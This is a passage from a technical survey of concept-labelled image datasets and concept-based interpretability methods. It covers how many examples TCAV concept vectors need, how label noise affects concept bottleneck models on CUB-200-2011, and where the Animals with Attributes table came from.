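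Several other public collections of scenes have concept labels. The SUN Attribute database covers properties of a whole scene, such as its materials or what people do there, and three crowd workers judged every attribute for every image. Visual Genome has far more images and an open vocabulary, but it marks objects with boxes instead of exact outlines. Its workers described what they noticed, so a missing label doesn't mean the object is absent, and anyone who needs reliable negative examples has to check them. COCO has exact outlines but a short list of objects. Neither SUN Attribute nor Visual Genome can replace Broden in Network Dissection, which needs exact outlines, but both can supply images for concept activation vectors.

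| Dataset | Size | Level of label | Annotators | Known cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 63,305 images, 1,197 concepts | Mostly pixel; image for scenes and textures | Those of its five sources; a program for colours | No separate total | A published script rebuilds it from its sources; a user has reported the direct download as dead |
| ADE20K | 27,574 images released | Pixel | One expert | Roughly 2,600 to 3,900 hours for the first 25,210 images (estimate above) | Free after registration |
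| SUN Attribute | 14,340 images, 102 attributes | Image | Crowd workers, three per label | About 4.4 million judgements | Public release |
| Visual Genome | 108,077 images | Box | About 33,000 crowd workers | Six months of collection | Public release |
| COCO | About 328,000 images, 91 categories | Pixel | Crowd workers | More than 70,000 hours | Public release |

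## Texture photographs for concept activation vectors: how many examples are enough

The standard demonstration of TCAV uses textures from Broden. An analyst takes the photographs labelled "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", fits a concept activation vector (CAV) for each texture, and checks which texture raises a network's score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues found that "striped" did, as expected. At one layer "dotted" also scored highly, but its vectors failed the significance test.

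Checking 60 photographs for stripes takes two minutes at the two seconds per judgement assumed earlier, though finding the photographs takes longer.

### The suggested numbers

Kim and colleagues used 30 photographs per concept, which was enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts did. This agreed with earlier images generated by computer to strongly activate the network's dumbbell class, which showed dumbbells with an arm attached.

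Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that the TCAV paper got good results with only 10 to 20 examples. Their own method used 50 photographs per class, from which a program cut out segments and grouped similar ones into concepts. Nobody labelled those segments, so the figure of 50 is not a recommendation for how many examples to label.

In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) recommend at least 60 examples. On three networks, vectors fitted with more than 60 photographs separated the concept from random images with consistently high accuracy. They increased the numbers of concept and random photographs together, so the test doesn't show which increase mattered.

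Accuracy is also a weak criterion, since very different vectors can separate the same photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept 60 concept photographs fixed and changed only the random ones. With the usual classifier, a linear support vector machine, two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network. The cosine similarity of 0.087 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between two probe datasets therefore seems less striking, because vectors can differ widely even when the concept photographs are identical.

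### Adding random photographs

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly this disagreement shrinks as the analyst adds random photographs. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a simple kind of CAV, the average activation of the concept photographs minus the average activation of $N$ random ones. If the concept photographs stay fixed, only the second average varies between runs. The variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $N$, so

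$$\text{Var}(v_N) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the variance of the random photographs' activations, added up over all neurons.

Their main theorem extends this rate to logistic regression, a common classifier for fitting CAVs. Write $\beta_N$ for the vector fitted with $N$ random photographs and $\beta_\infty$ for the vector it approaches. Then

$$\sqrt{N}(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \rightarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

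For large $N$, in other words, the errors follow a bell curve whose variance shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so doubling the number of random photographs halves it. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The random photographs surround the average concept photograph. Whichever direction one moves from it in the space of activations, some share of them lies that way.
- The classifier's baseline keeps pace with the imbalance. As random photographs come to outnumber concept photographs, its baseline odds for the concept fall in proportion to $1/N$.
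- The vector approaches some fixed limit as $N$ grows.
- Extreme activations are rare enough. This always holds if activations can't exceed some maximum.

(Turning the result into a statement about variances takes one more technical condition, which stops rare but enormous errors from dominating.)

The theorem assumes that the vector converges and gives the rate at which it does. Its limit depends on the concept photographs.

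To test the rate, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 vectors at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, added up the variances of all the vectors' components, and repeated the experiment ten times. One of the models was CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Its zebra "score" was how well a photograph matched the phrase "a photo of a zebra". For one of its layers, the curve that best fitted the variability was $6.72/N + 0.0788$:

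| Random photographs, $N$ | $6.72/N$ | Constant | Variability | Constant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.672 | 0.079 | 0.751 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.146 | 54% |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.079 | 0.101 | 78% |

Increasing the number of random photographs from 10 to 100 cuts the variability by a factor of about five. Tripling the number to 300 cuts the remaining variability by less than a third, and on this curve, adding more could remove at most 22% of what remains. If the vectors have length 1, the average cosine similarity between runs is 0.25 with 10 photographs, 0.85 with 100 and 0.90 with 300.

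The constant is a lower limit for someone who only adds random photographs. The theorem contains no such limit, so the constant describes the range from 10 to 300 and might shrink beyond it. It also depends heavily on how the analyst computes the vector. On two layers of ResNet-50, a common image network, the constant was 0.06 to 0.10 with logistic regression, about 0.5 with a support vector machine, and at most 0.011 with the difference of averages. Switching to the difference of averages may therefore help more than collecting thousands of extra images. In the master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) had already recommended this method for its consistency, and the version by Schmalwasser and colleagues is on average 46 times faster than a support vector machine.

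Every run used the same set of striped photographs, so neither term of the curve includes the error from choosing one set rather than another.

### Why the score can stay unstable

Each photograph's sensitivity settles at the same $1/N$ rate as the vector, but the TCAV score counts only whether the sensitivity is positive.

In a hypothetical set of 100 zebra photographs, the sensitivity is clearly positive for 60, clearly negative for 30, and would be exactly zero for the other ten if the vector had no error. Every fitted vector has a small error, which makes the sensitivity of those ten slightly positive or slightly negative. If all ten shift in the same direction, the score, which is the fraction of photographs with positive sensitivity, can be 0.70 in one run and 0.60 in the next. Using ten times as many random photographs makes the error smaller, but the score depends only on the sign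 of each sensitivity, so it can still change by the same amount.

Wenkmann and Garreau call these photographs borderline points and suggest they are why the variance of the score often stops falling while the vector keeps improving. If a photograph's sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, its sign will stop changing once the error in the vector is small enough. Some of the plateaus they observed up to $N = 300$ may therefore be slow declines.

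This matters much more in some cases than in others. On the same CLIP layer, the fitted curve for the score gives a standard deviation of 0.105 with 10 random photographs, 0.042 with 100 and 0.033 with 300. An error of that size hardly affects a score of 0.9. For a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, the standard deviation for the concept "female" at one layer, with a support vector machine, is still about 0.24 with 300 random examples. One run could easily give 0.5, meaning no consistent effect, and the next 0.7.

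Averaging solves this problem because the runs are independent. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $s$ scores has variance $\sigma^2/s$, whether or not borderline photographs cause the variance. Suppose an analyst has 300 random photographs for the CLIP layer. A single run with all 300 gives a score with a standard deviation of 0.033. Ten runs of 30 give noisier individual scores (about 0.06 each), but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.020. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable score, and a single large run for someone who needs the vector itself, for example to steer a network's behaviour.

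Averaging over many runs can make a negligible difference statistically significant. With the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically use and a standard deviation of 0.033, an average score of 0.51 would differ significantly from 0.5.

### Adding photographs of the concept

In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau instead vary $M$, the number of concept examples, by drawing subsets from one pool, and keep the procedure for random images the same. More examples generally made the vectors and sensitivities more stable for photographs, text, tables and image-text models. The scores improved less regularly, again because of borderline points.

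For the difference of averages, it is easy to see when concept photographs become the bottleneck. If the analyst draws both sets at random, the two variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{M} + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ describes the spread of the concept photographs. With 60 striped and 300 random photographs, and similar spreads, the striped ones account for five sixths of the variance. Doubling them would remove 42% of the total, while doubling the random ones would remove 8%. (Striped photographs probably vary less than random ones, which would narrow the gap.)

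Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger set can still depict the concept badly. They draw all their subsets from the same pool, so their experiment measures how much the vector depends on which photographs are drawn, but does not reveal faults that run through the whole pool. If nine in ten "striped" photographs show fabric, 200 of them will produce a very stable vector that partly represents fabric. Thirty photographs of striped fish, walls, shirts and flags would produce a less stable vector that represents stripes better.

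### Rare concepts in weather forecasting

For common textures, the choice between 30 and 60 photographs is hardly worth arguing about. For rare things, a higher minimum means giving up concepts. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, worked with Korea's weather agency to explain a network that predicts rainfall from radar images up to six hours ahead. Their concepts are mostly weather mechanisms, such as "typhoon" and "easterlies rainfall". They compiled 7,343 labelled samples from forecasters' reports, case studies, internal material and earlier classifications of heavy rain, then compared three minimum numbers of samples per concept:

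| Samples required | Concepts left | Average importance score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 0.115 ± 0.022 |
| 20 | 63 | 0.084 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 82 | 0.098 ± 0.024 |

The importance score is an adapted TCAV score. Kim, Choi and colleagues saw no trend in it and chose a minimum of 20 examples per concept, which kept 20 more concepts than a minimum of 50 would have.

That choice is reasonable, but the scores are poor evidence for it. They measure how much a vector affects the network's output, and a vector that represents the wrong thing can affect it just as much. A better test would be to refit the vectors for concepts with plenty of samples, using only ten samples each, and measure how much worse they recognise new cases.

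The 39 concepts with 10 to 49 samples are also the most exposed to labelling mistakes, since a single wrong label can be as much as a tenth of a concept's samples. Kim, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their labels depends on individual forecasters and suggest letting several people vote. Getting more samples is harder, because an agency that wants more examples of a rare storm has to wait for such storms to occur.

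### Vectors that represent more than their name

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied what a CAV contains besides the concept it is named after. They generated images of small shapes with known colours and textures to control which concepts occurred together, and trained a network on each version of the images.

The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity when every combination of colour and shape was equally common. They became slightly similar when triangles were the only red shapes, and almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept when red and triangles always appeared together. Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled.

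Entanglement can produce false explanations. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" should score highly, and this was the result with the evenly mixed images. With the images in which only triangles were red, "red" also scored highly. This network is unlikely to have relied on red, because it recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, but it could have used red as a weak hint without making mistakes. Adding more examples of red from images in which only triangles are red would not separate "red" from "triangle".

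Concepts that exclude each other are linked as well. An object in these images has only one colour, and the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A high score for "red" can therefore partly reflect the absence of blue.

A vector can also depend on where the concept appears. In a convolutional network, activations form a grid that roughly preserves positions in the image, so the CAV has a set of components for each grid position. Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of the vector at each position $(i,j)$ over all channels $d$:

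$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{ijd}^2}$$

When the example images had stripes only on the left, the large values were on the left too. The vector therefore represented "stripes on the left", and a TCAV score based on it would largely exclude the network's response to stripes elsewhere. A set with stripes in all positions gave an even map on average, though single vectors could still be uneven. This dependence can be used to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on its position. For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left scored highly, while those for the right often had no significant effect.

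The choice of layer matters even when the vectors look accurate. In ResNet-50, vectors for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. The score at a late layer suggested that stripes make the model more likely to predict "tiger", while scores at earlier layers suggested no effect. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors at several layers, comparing related concepts and mapping how the vectors depend on position in the image, none of which requires more labels.

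Their last experiment, however, shows that for some concepts experts also have to label negative examples, meaning photographs that lack the concept. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for clinical concepts that experts had labelled, using 70 photographs per concept. These vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random photographs, and 60% to 75% accurate when experts had marked the negative examples as lacking the concept. Vectors for simple features that the researchers labelled themselves, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80% to 90% with the same number of examples. Random photographs of skin lesions probably show many of the clinical concepts too, which makes them poor negative examples.

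## CUB-200-2011: bird attributes labelled by crowd workers

Few public datasets have the complete concept labels that a concept bottleneck model (CBM) needs. CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs, has them and has become a standard test for CBMs.

CUB extends a smaller collection from 2010. According to *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, the 2010 images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered them. The collection was meant for studying how well computers distinguish similar categories, in this case 200 species of bird. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, roughly doubled the number of photographs per species and added the positions of body parts. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, lists 11,788 photographs, or about 59 per species. Each photograph has 312 binary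 attributes, such as whether the bird has a red belly or a curved bill.

Several workers checked the images and annotations, but Koh and colleagues report that each attribute label came from a single non-expert worker. Some attributes are also hard to tell apart, so for the same species one worker might choose "red" for the belly and another "rufous", a reddish brown. The dataset records which parts of the bird are visible and how certain the worker was of each label, on a scale from 1 to 4.

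### What the labels would cost

Labelling 312 attributes in each of 11,788 images takes about 3.7 million judgements. At the 2.2 seconds per concept that Ramaswamy and colleagues measured for short lists, this would take about 2,200 hours with one worker per label, slightly less than the 2,600 to 3,900 hours estimated earlier for ADE20K's outlines. At 12 dollars an hour, the labels would cost about 27,000 dollars, or about 80,000 dollars with three workers per label. These are estimates, not recorded costs.

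The true figure may be lower because many attributes are alternative answers to the same question. A worker who picks a wing colour from a menu labels every wing-colour attribute at once. The 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept form 28 such groups. If 28 choices also covered the full list, and each took ten seconds, labelling would take about 900 hours and cost 11,000 dollars.

### One set of labels per species

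Koh and colleagues replaced the workers' noisy labels with a majority vote, so a species has an attribute only if more than half of its photographs have that label. They then kept only the 112 of 312 attributes that were present in at least ten species, discarding almost two thirds of the attributes and of the work that went into them. This left a table of 200 species by 112 concepts, or 22,400 values.

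Majority voting is very effective against random mistakes. The training half of CUB has about 30 photographs of each species, so if each label had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Voting is much less effective when workers are split between similar answers. If 45% choose "red" for a species' belly and 40% choose "rufous", neither colour gets a majority, so the species is labelled with neither.

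Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is also wrong for some birds that look different from the rest of their species because of their sex or age. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red shoulder patch, while females are a streaky brown. If most of the photographs show males, the females are labelled as having black wings too, and a model that correctly answers "brown" for a female is marked wrong. To match the label, the model has to recognise the species from other clues and then give the female a male's wing colour, whereas a CBM is supposed to predict the attributes first and use them to identify the species.

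Hidden parts encourage the same habit, since a bird keeps the label "white belly" when a branch covers its belly. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary training adds more such cases, because training images are routinely cropped at random to vary them, and a crop can remove the tail but not the tail's label. In one example, they blocked out part of a photograph of a bird with white underparts, and a CBM trained in the usual way gave "white underparts" a probability of 1%, though an uncertain prediction would have been more sensible. Labels of 0 and 1 can't teach a model to make uncertain predictions in such cases.

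The vote also affects corrections. Koh and colleagues simulated a user who corrects the model's concepts. They took the correct values from the species table, but set hidden concepts to "absent". A hidden white belly is therefore labelled present during training and absent during correction. Koh and colleagues call their results for birds optimistic, because the simulated user never makes a mistake and every bird matches its species. If a real user correctly entered "brown" for a female blackbird, the correction would contradict the table.

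### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how wrong labels affect a CBM. They started from the 112 voted concepts and flipped each concept label in the training set between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. They did the same with Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. In the main experiments they trained the two parts of the model independently, so the part that predicts the species learned from the concept labels rather than from predicted concepts.

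| Labels flipped | CUB: concept accuracy | CUB: task accuracy | AwA2: concept accuracy | AwA2: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels on CUB lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points, and flipping 40% left the model almost useless. Accuracy on AwA2 fell much less until the last increase in flipped labels. A likely reason is that AwA2 has about 750 photographs per species, so random errors average out more easily. The model also has only 50 species to tell apart.

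Wrong species labels did far less harm than wrong concept labels. When Park and colleagues flipped both kinds, the model did about as badly as with wrong concept labels alone. They attribute this to the simple second part of the model, a weighted sum that can't memorise many wrong labels. It also helps that the wrong labels are spread across many species. If 40% of the crows are each labelled as a random other species, "crow" is still by far the most common label for a crow.

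### How most concepts can be right and the species wrong

Concept accuracy is still 85.4%, compared with a task accuracy of 4.0%. With 112 concepts per bird, that concept accuracy means an average of about 16 wrong concepts, up from about 4.

The figure is also less impressive than it sounds because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues report an average of about nine absent labels for each present one, but their accuracy and F1 scores together imply that about a fifth of all labels are "present". A model that always predicted "absent" would be right 80% to 90% of the time. The trained model is no more accurate than that when 40% of the labels are flipped.

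The errors also fall on the concepts that matter most. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy drops by more than the average drop over all 112:

$$\text{acc}^{\text{clean}}_{c} - \text{acc}^{\text{noisy}}_{c} > \frac{1}{112}\sum_{j=1}^{112}\left(\text{acc}^{\text{clean}}_{j} - \text{acc}^{\text{noisy}}_{j}\right)$$

About 23% of concepts meet this condition. With 40% of labels flipped, the model got these right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the model's decision were all from this susceptible group.

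Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and note that random flips drown out rare concepts. A simpler explanation, which they don't test, also fits the numbers. For each species, the susceptible concepts may be mostly the ones that are present. All photographs of a species have the same true labels, so an accuracy below 50% means that the model usually predicts the opposite of the right label. A model biased towards "absent" would do this for present concepts while getting nearly all the absent ones right. The share of susceptible concepts, 23%, is also close to the share of "present" labels. If this explanation is correct, the model can no longer identify most of the features a bird has, and its high accuracy on the other concepts comes from predicting "absent" for features the bird lacks.

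### Why correcting every concept is not enough

Correcting a model's wrong concepts did not fully make up for training it on wrong labels. Park and colleagues replaced all 112 predicted concepts with their true values. The model trained on clean labels then named 99.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1% for the models trained with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, the corrected model was still less accurate than the clean model without corrections.

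This is because the second part of the model also learned from the flipped labels. A typical bird has about 22 of the 112 concepts. Flipping 40% of the labels removes about nine of these and adds about 36 that the bird doesn't have, so most of its "present" labels are false. Suppose two species differ only in that one has a grey back. Before flipping, the label "grey back" appears on all 30 training photographs of one species and none of the other. After flipping, it appears on about 18 and 12. These counts vary randomly by two or three photographs either way, so the difference is easy to miss.

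In the model trained on clean labels, "grey back" was one of the main concepts for Le Conte's sparrow, but in the model trained with 40% of labels flipped, its weight was close to zero. Even when the concepts are corrected, the second part of the model still combines them with the wrong weights.

At lower noise, corrections work well if the user starts with the concepts the model is least sure of. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting ten of these concepts raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, which is higher than the model trained on clean labels achieved without corrections. Correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised it only to 62.1%. With 40% flipped, correcting the least certain concepts raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%. Mistaken corrections did more harm to models trained on noisy labels than to the model trained on clean labels, which tolerated a few.

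### Joint training hides the damage

The collapse to 4.0% depends on training the two parts separately. Park and colleagues also trained them jointly, so that errors in the final answer could reshape the concepts:

| Labels flipped | CUB: concept accuracy | CUB: task accuracy | AwA2: concept accuracy | AwA2: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.9% | 75.2% | 74.2% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 78.4% | 69.2% | 70.1% | 83.0% |
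| 30% | 67.6% | 59.8% | 65.4% | 82.2% |
| 40% | 57.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 81.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the joint model for birds identified the species correctly half the time, but its concept predictions were only slightly more accurate than coin tosses. On AwA2, the joint model classified more than 80% of animals correctly with equally inaccurate concepts. The concept values must therefore carry other information about the species, which is the leakage described earlier.

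The joint model's failure is arguably worse for someone who wants explanations. An ordinary accuracy test will show that the separately trained model doesn't work, but the joint model passes that test while giving false reasons for its answers. Checking the concepts would expose the problem, but that requires correct concept labels, at least for a test set.

### Training that tolerates errors

Park and colleagues' remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training method that looks for weights whose performance hardly changes when they shift slightly. With weights $w$, training loss $\ell$ and a small radius $\rho$, the goal is

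$$\min_w \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \ell(w+\varepsilon)$$

At each step, the program moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Following earlier work, Park and colleagues argue that this keeps the weights and activations small and so limits the influence of wrong labels.

SAM's gains are modest. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy on the susceptible concepts from 39.6% to 43.7% and task accuracy from 4.0% to 5.0%. With 20% flipped, it recovered about 4 of the 24 points lost. It also added 4.7 points when no labels were flipped, so on CUB it seems to improve training in general rather than counter noise specifically. On AwA2, the gain grew with the noise, from 1.3 points on clean labels to 4.7 points with 40% flipped.

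Penaloza and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, concept preference optimisation (CPO), borrows from the training of language models, where a model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. The usual loss treats each concept label as correct. CPO assumes only that the label is better than the model's own guess. If $\pi(c|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to concept values $c$ for image $x$, the loss in its simplest form is

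$$L_{CPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(c|x) - \log \pi(c'|x)\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the label, $c'$ is a guess drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When the guess matches the label, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing. When they differ, the loss is the usual one. A wrong label therefore does no harm when the guess is the same wrong value.

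For a single concept, the usual loss produces an update of size $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the label. The average update under CPO has size $(1-\pi)^2$, which is never larger. Penaloza and colleagues use this to prove that wrong labels shift CPO's updates no more than they shift those of the usual loss.

The proof is weaker support than it seems, because CPO also shrinks the updates from correct labels, and shrinks them proportionally more. If a model is 90% sure that a belly is white, the update from a correct label falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the update from a wrong label falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The wrong label's update is then 81 times as large as the correct label's, instead of nine times.

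The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. In one, Penaloza and colleagues altered labels within groups of related concepts, for example by changing a bird's wing label from red to brown, and trained the two parts jointly. Concept quality in the table is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an image with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

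| CUB groups altered | Task accuracy, usual loss | Task accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, usual loss | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

At the highest noise level, CPO lost 2 points of task accuracy, compared with 7 for the usual loss. But its concept AUC fell almost as much, by 0.26 compared with 0.29. A model that names 78% of the birds correctly with a concept AUC of 0.695 has the same problem as Park and colleagues' joint models. This may be because CPO's smaller updates let the species labels influence the concepts more.

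On AwA2, the benefit was in the concepts. With 40% of groups altered, both losses gave a task accuracy of about 88%, but the concept AUC was 0.889 with CPO and 0.735 with the usual loss. (The first figure needs some caution, since CPO scored only 0.845 with 30% altered.)

### Random flips and human mistakes

Penaloza and colleagues object that random flips may not be realistic, because human mistakes follow patterns. A worker in poor light may mistake red wings for brown ones, but is unlikely to report that a bird has red, blue and green wings at once, a kind of error that random flips often produce.

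Their altered groups are one response to this. They also flipped labels according to the workers' certainty ratings: 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of those with the next, and so on up to 40% of those with the lowest. Task accuracy was 73.3% with the usual loss and 79.3% with CPO, both within about 2 points of the results on clean labels. Concept AUC fell more, from 0.937 to 0.876 with the usual loss and from 0.952 to 0.913 with CPO.

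Structured mistakes can also do harm. Swapping one value for another in 40% of the 28 groups changes about 22 of the 112 labels, or a fifth. The usual loss then gave 68.2%, much like the 69.2% that Park and colleagues got from joint training with a fifth of the labels flipped at random. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks. Park and colleagues also tried flips within groups and between neighbouring concepts on the list, and found broadly the same decline as with random flips.

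Structure matters more for how easily someone can repair the labels. Because the flips are independent, a second majority vote within each species would remove nearly all of them at 20% noise, and would leave about 1% of the values wrong at 30% noise and about 14% at 40%. Anyone who knows that the labels describe species can therefore correct most of the flips before training. This wouldn't work for x-rays, where two patients with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms, or for mistakes that many workers share, such as calling a rufous belly red.

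Both studies add artificial errors to voted labels, although CUB's original labels already contain real errors. A more direct test would train one model on the original labels for the 112 concepts and another on the voted labels, then compare both models' predictions with new labels from bird experts on a few hundred photographs. The experts would have to describe each individual bird rather than its species, or the comparison would favour the model trained on voted labels.

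### Using a quarter of the concepts

Labelling fewer concepts saves money. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tested the effect by training models on random subsets of the 112 concepts. Ordinary CBMs lost accuracy as the number of concepts fell, because the second part of the model cannot distinguish two species that differ only in unlabelled concepts.

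Their alternative, the concept embedding model (CEM), gives each concept more room. It computes two lists of 16 numbers for each concept, $u$ for when the concept is present and $v$ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the predicted probability $p$ that the concept is present:

$$\text{mixed list} = v + p\,(u - v)$$

To correct a concept, the user sets $p$ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two lists.

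The CEM classified 76.8% of the birds correctly with 28 concepts and 77.1% with all 112. At 2.2 seconds per label, labelling 28 concepts on every photograph would take about 200 hours instead of 800.

High task accuracy with few concepts doesn't mean that the missing labels were unnecessary. A network of the same size without any concept labels reached 73.4%. The 28 lists hold 448 numbers, enough to carry a lot of information unrelated to the concepts the lists are named after. Explanations are also limited to the 28 labelled concepts, even if the model relies on others.

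Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then tried to predict the other 84 concepts from those lists with a simple linear classifier, which was right 94.3% of the time. A comparison model, which stored the same amount of information without tying it to particular concepts, reached 91.8%. They take this as a sign that the CEM's lists are easier to interpret, but it could equally be a sign of leakage. On CUB, the species determines all 112 values, so any list that reveals the species also reveals the 84 missing concepts. Their pictures support this reading, because the lists group birds by species within the images that share a concept such as "white wings".

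### Birds in unfamiliar places

In most tests on CUB, the new photographs resemble the training photographs, so a model can get the concepts right by relying on the surroundings. Koh and colleagues tested for this by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared in the same kind of place. Black-billed cuckoos, for instance, appeared on a forest path. For the test, they reassigned the places, and the cuckoos appeared in a coffee shop.

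When the backgrounds were changed, an ordinary network classified 37.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for a CBM with separately trained parts. The CBM has an advantage because every concept belongs to at least ten species, so "black wings" appears against at least ten backgrounds and no single background predicts it well. But the CBM's accuracy was still down from 76.0% on the original photographs, and its share of wrong concepts rose from 3.4% to 7.2%. The birds had not changed, so the CBM must have been predicting some of their attributes from the backgrounds.

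## Animals with Attributes: one table of labels for fifty species

CUB's crowd workers labelled every photograph separately, and Koh and colleagues then reduced these labels to one row of values per species. Animals with Attributes (AwA) has only per-species values, in a table of 50 animals by 85 attributes, such as "stripes", "hooves" and "smelly", which accompanies a large set of photographs. Every photograph of a zebra gets the zebra's row as its labels.

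The current version, AwA2, has 37,322 photographs. At the two seconds per judgement and 12 dollars an hour assumed earlier, with one person per label, the two ways of labelling them compare as follows:

| What people judge | Judgements | Hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each animal | 4,250 | 2.4 | 28 |
| Each photograph | 3,172,370 | 1,762 | 21,149 |

The table labels each animal once instead of labelling every photograph, which reduces the number of labels by a factor of 746, the average number of photographs per animal. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, offers the table in a 32-kilobyte package and the photographs in a 13-gigabyte one.

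### Where the table came from

The table is older than the photographs and comes from psychology. ISTA's page for the first version of the dataset, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), credits the table to two earlier works. The first, *Default Probability* (1991) by Osherson, Stern and colleagues, models how people judge probabilities when they have no statistics to go on, and compares the model with undergraduates' judgements about mammals. Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (2009), give a typical question from this field: if bears have sesamoid bones, are moose or salmon more likely to have them too? Osherson and colleagues' model relies on how similar the animals are, measured by their features.

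According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the ratings came from people who judged whether each of 48 animals had each of 85 features. (The lecturer cites a 1990 paper by Osherson and others, not the 1991 one.) The second work that ISTA credits, *Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model* (Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2006), introduces a program that sorts objects and features into groups. Its data covered 50 animals, so somebody had probably added two. That would explain why a note on the data, hosted by the University of Washington, credits the ratings only "primarily" to Osherson and colleagues.

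Kemp and Tenenbaum later thanked another researcher, Steven Sloman, for "sharing his copy" of the 1991 data, so researchers seem to have shared the table with one another. It is hard to establish who the raters were, how many of them judged each entry, or how much they agreed.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, collected 30,475 photographs to match the existing table's 50 animals. The public could not download those images, so Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, built AwA2 from new ones on Flickr, Wikipedia and similar sources, all with licences that allow free use. Because they kept the old table, the people who supplied AwA2's concept labels had never seen any of its photographs.

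### Recognising animals from the table alone

Lampert and colleagues wanted the table for zero-shot learning, which means recognising classes that have no training photographs. A model learns the attributes from 40 of the animals and uses the table to look up which attributes to expect in the other ten. Adding another animal takes 85 judgements, or about three minutes of work.

In the simplest version, a separate classifier predicts each attribute, and the program picks the animal whose row fits the predictions best:

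$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \prod_{m=1}^{85} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

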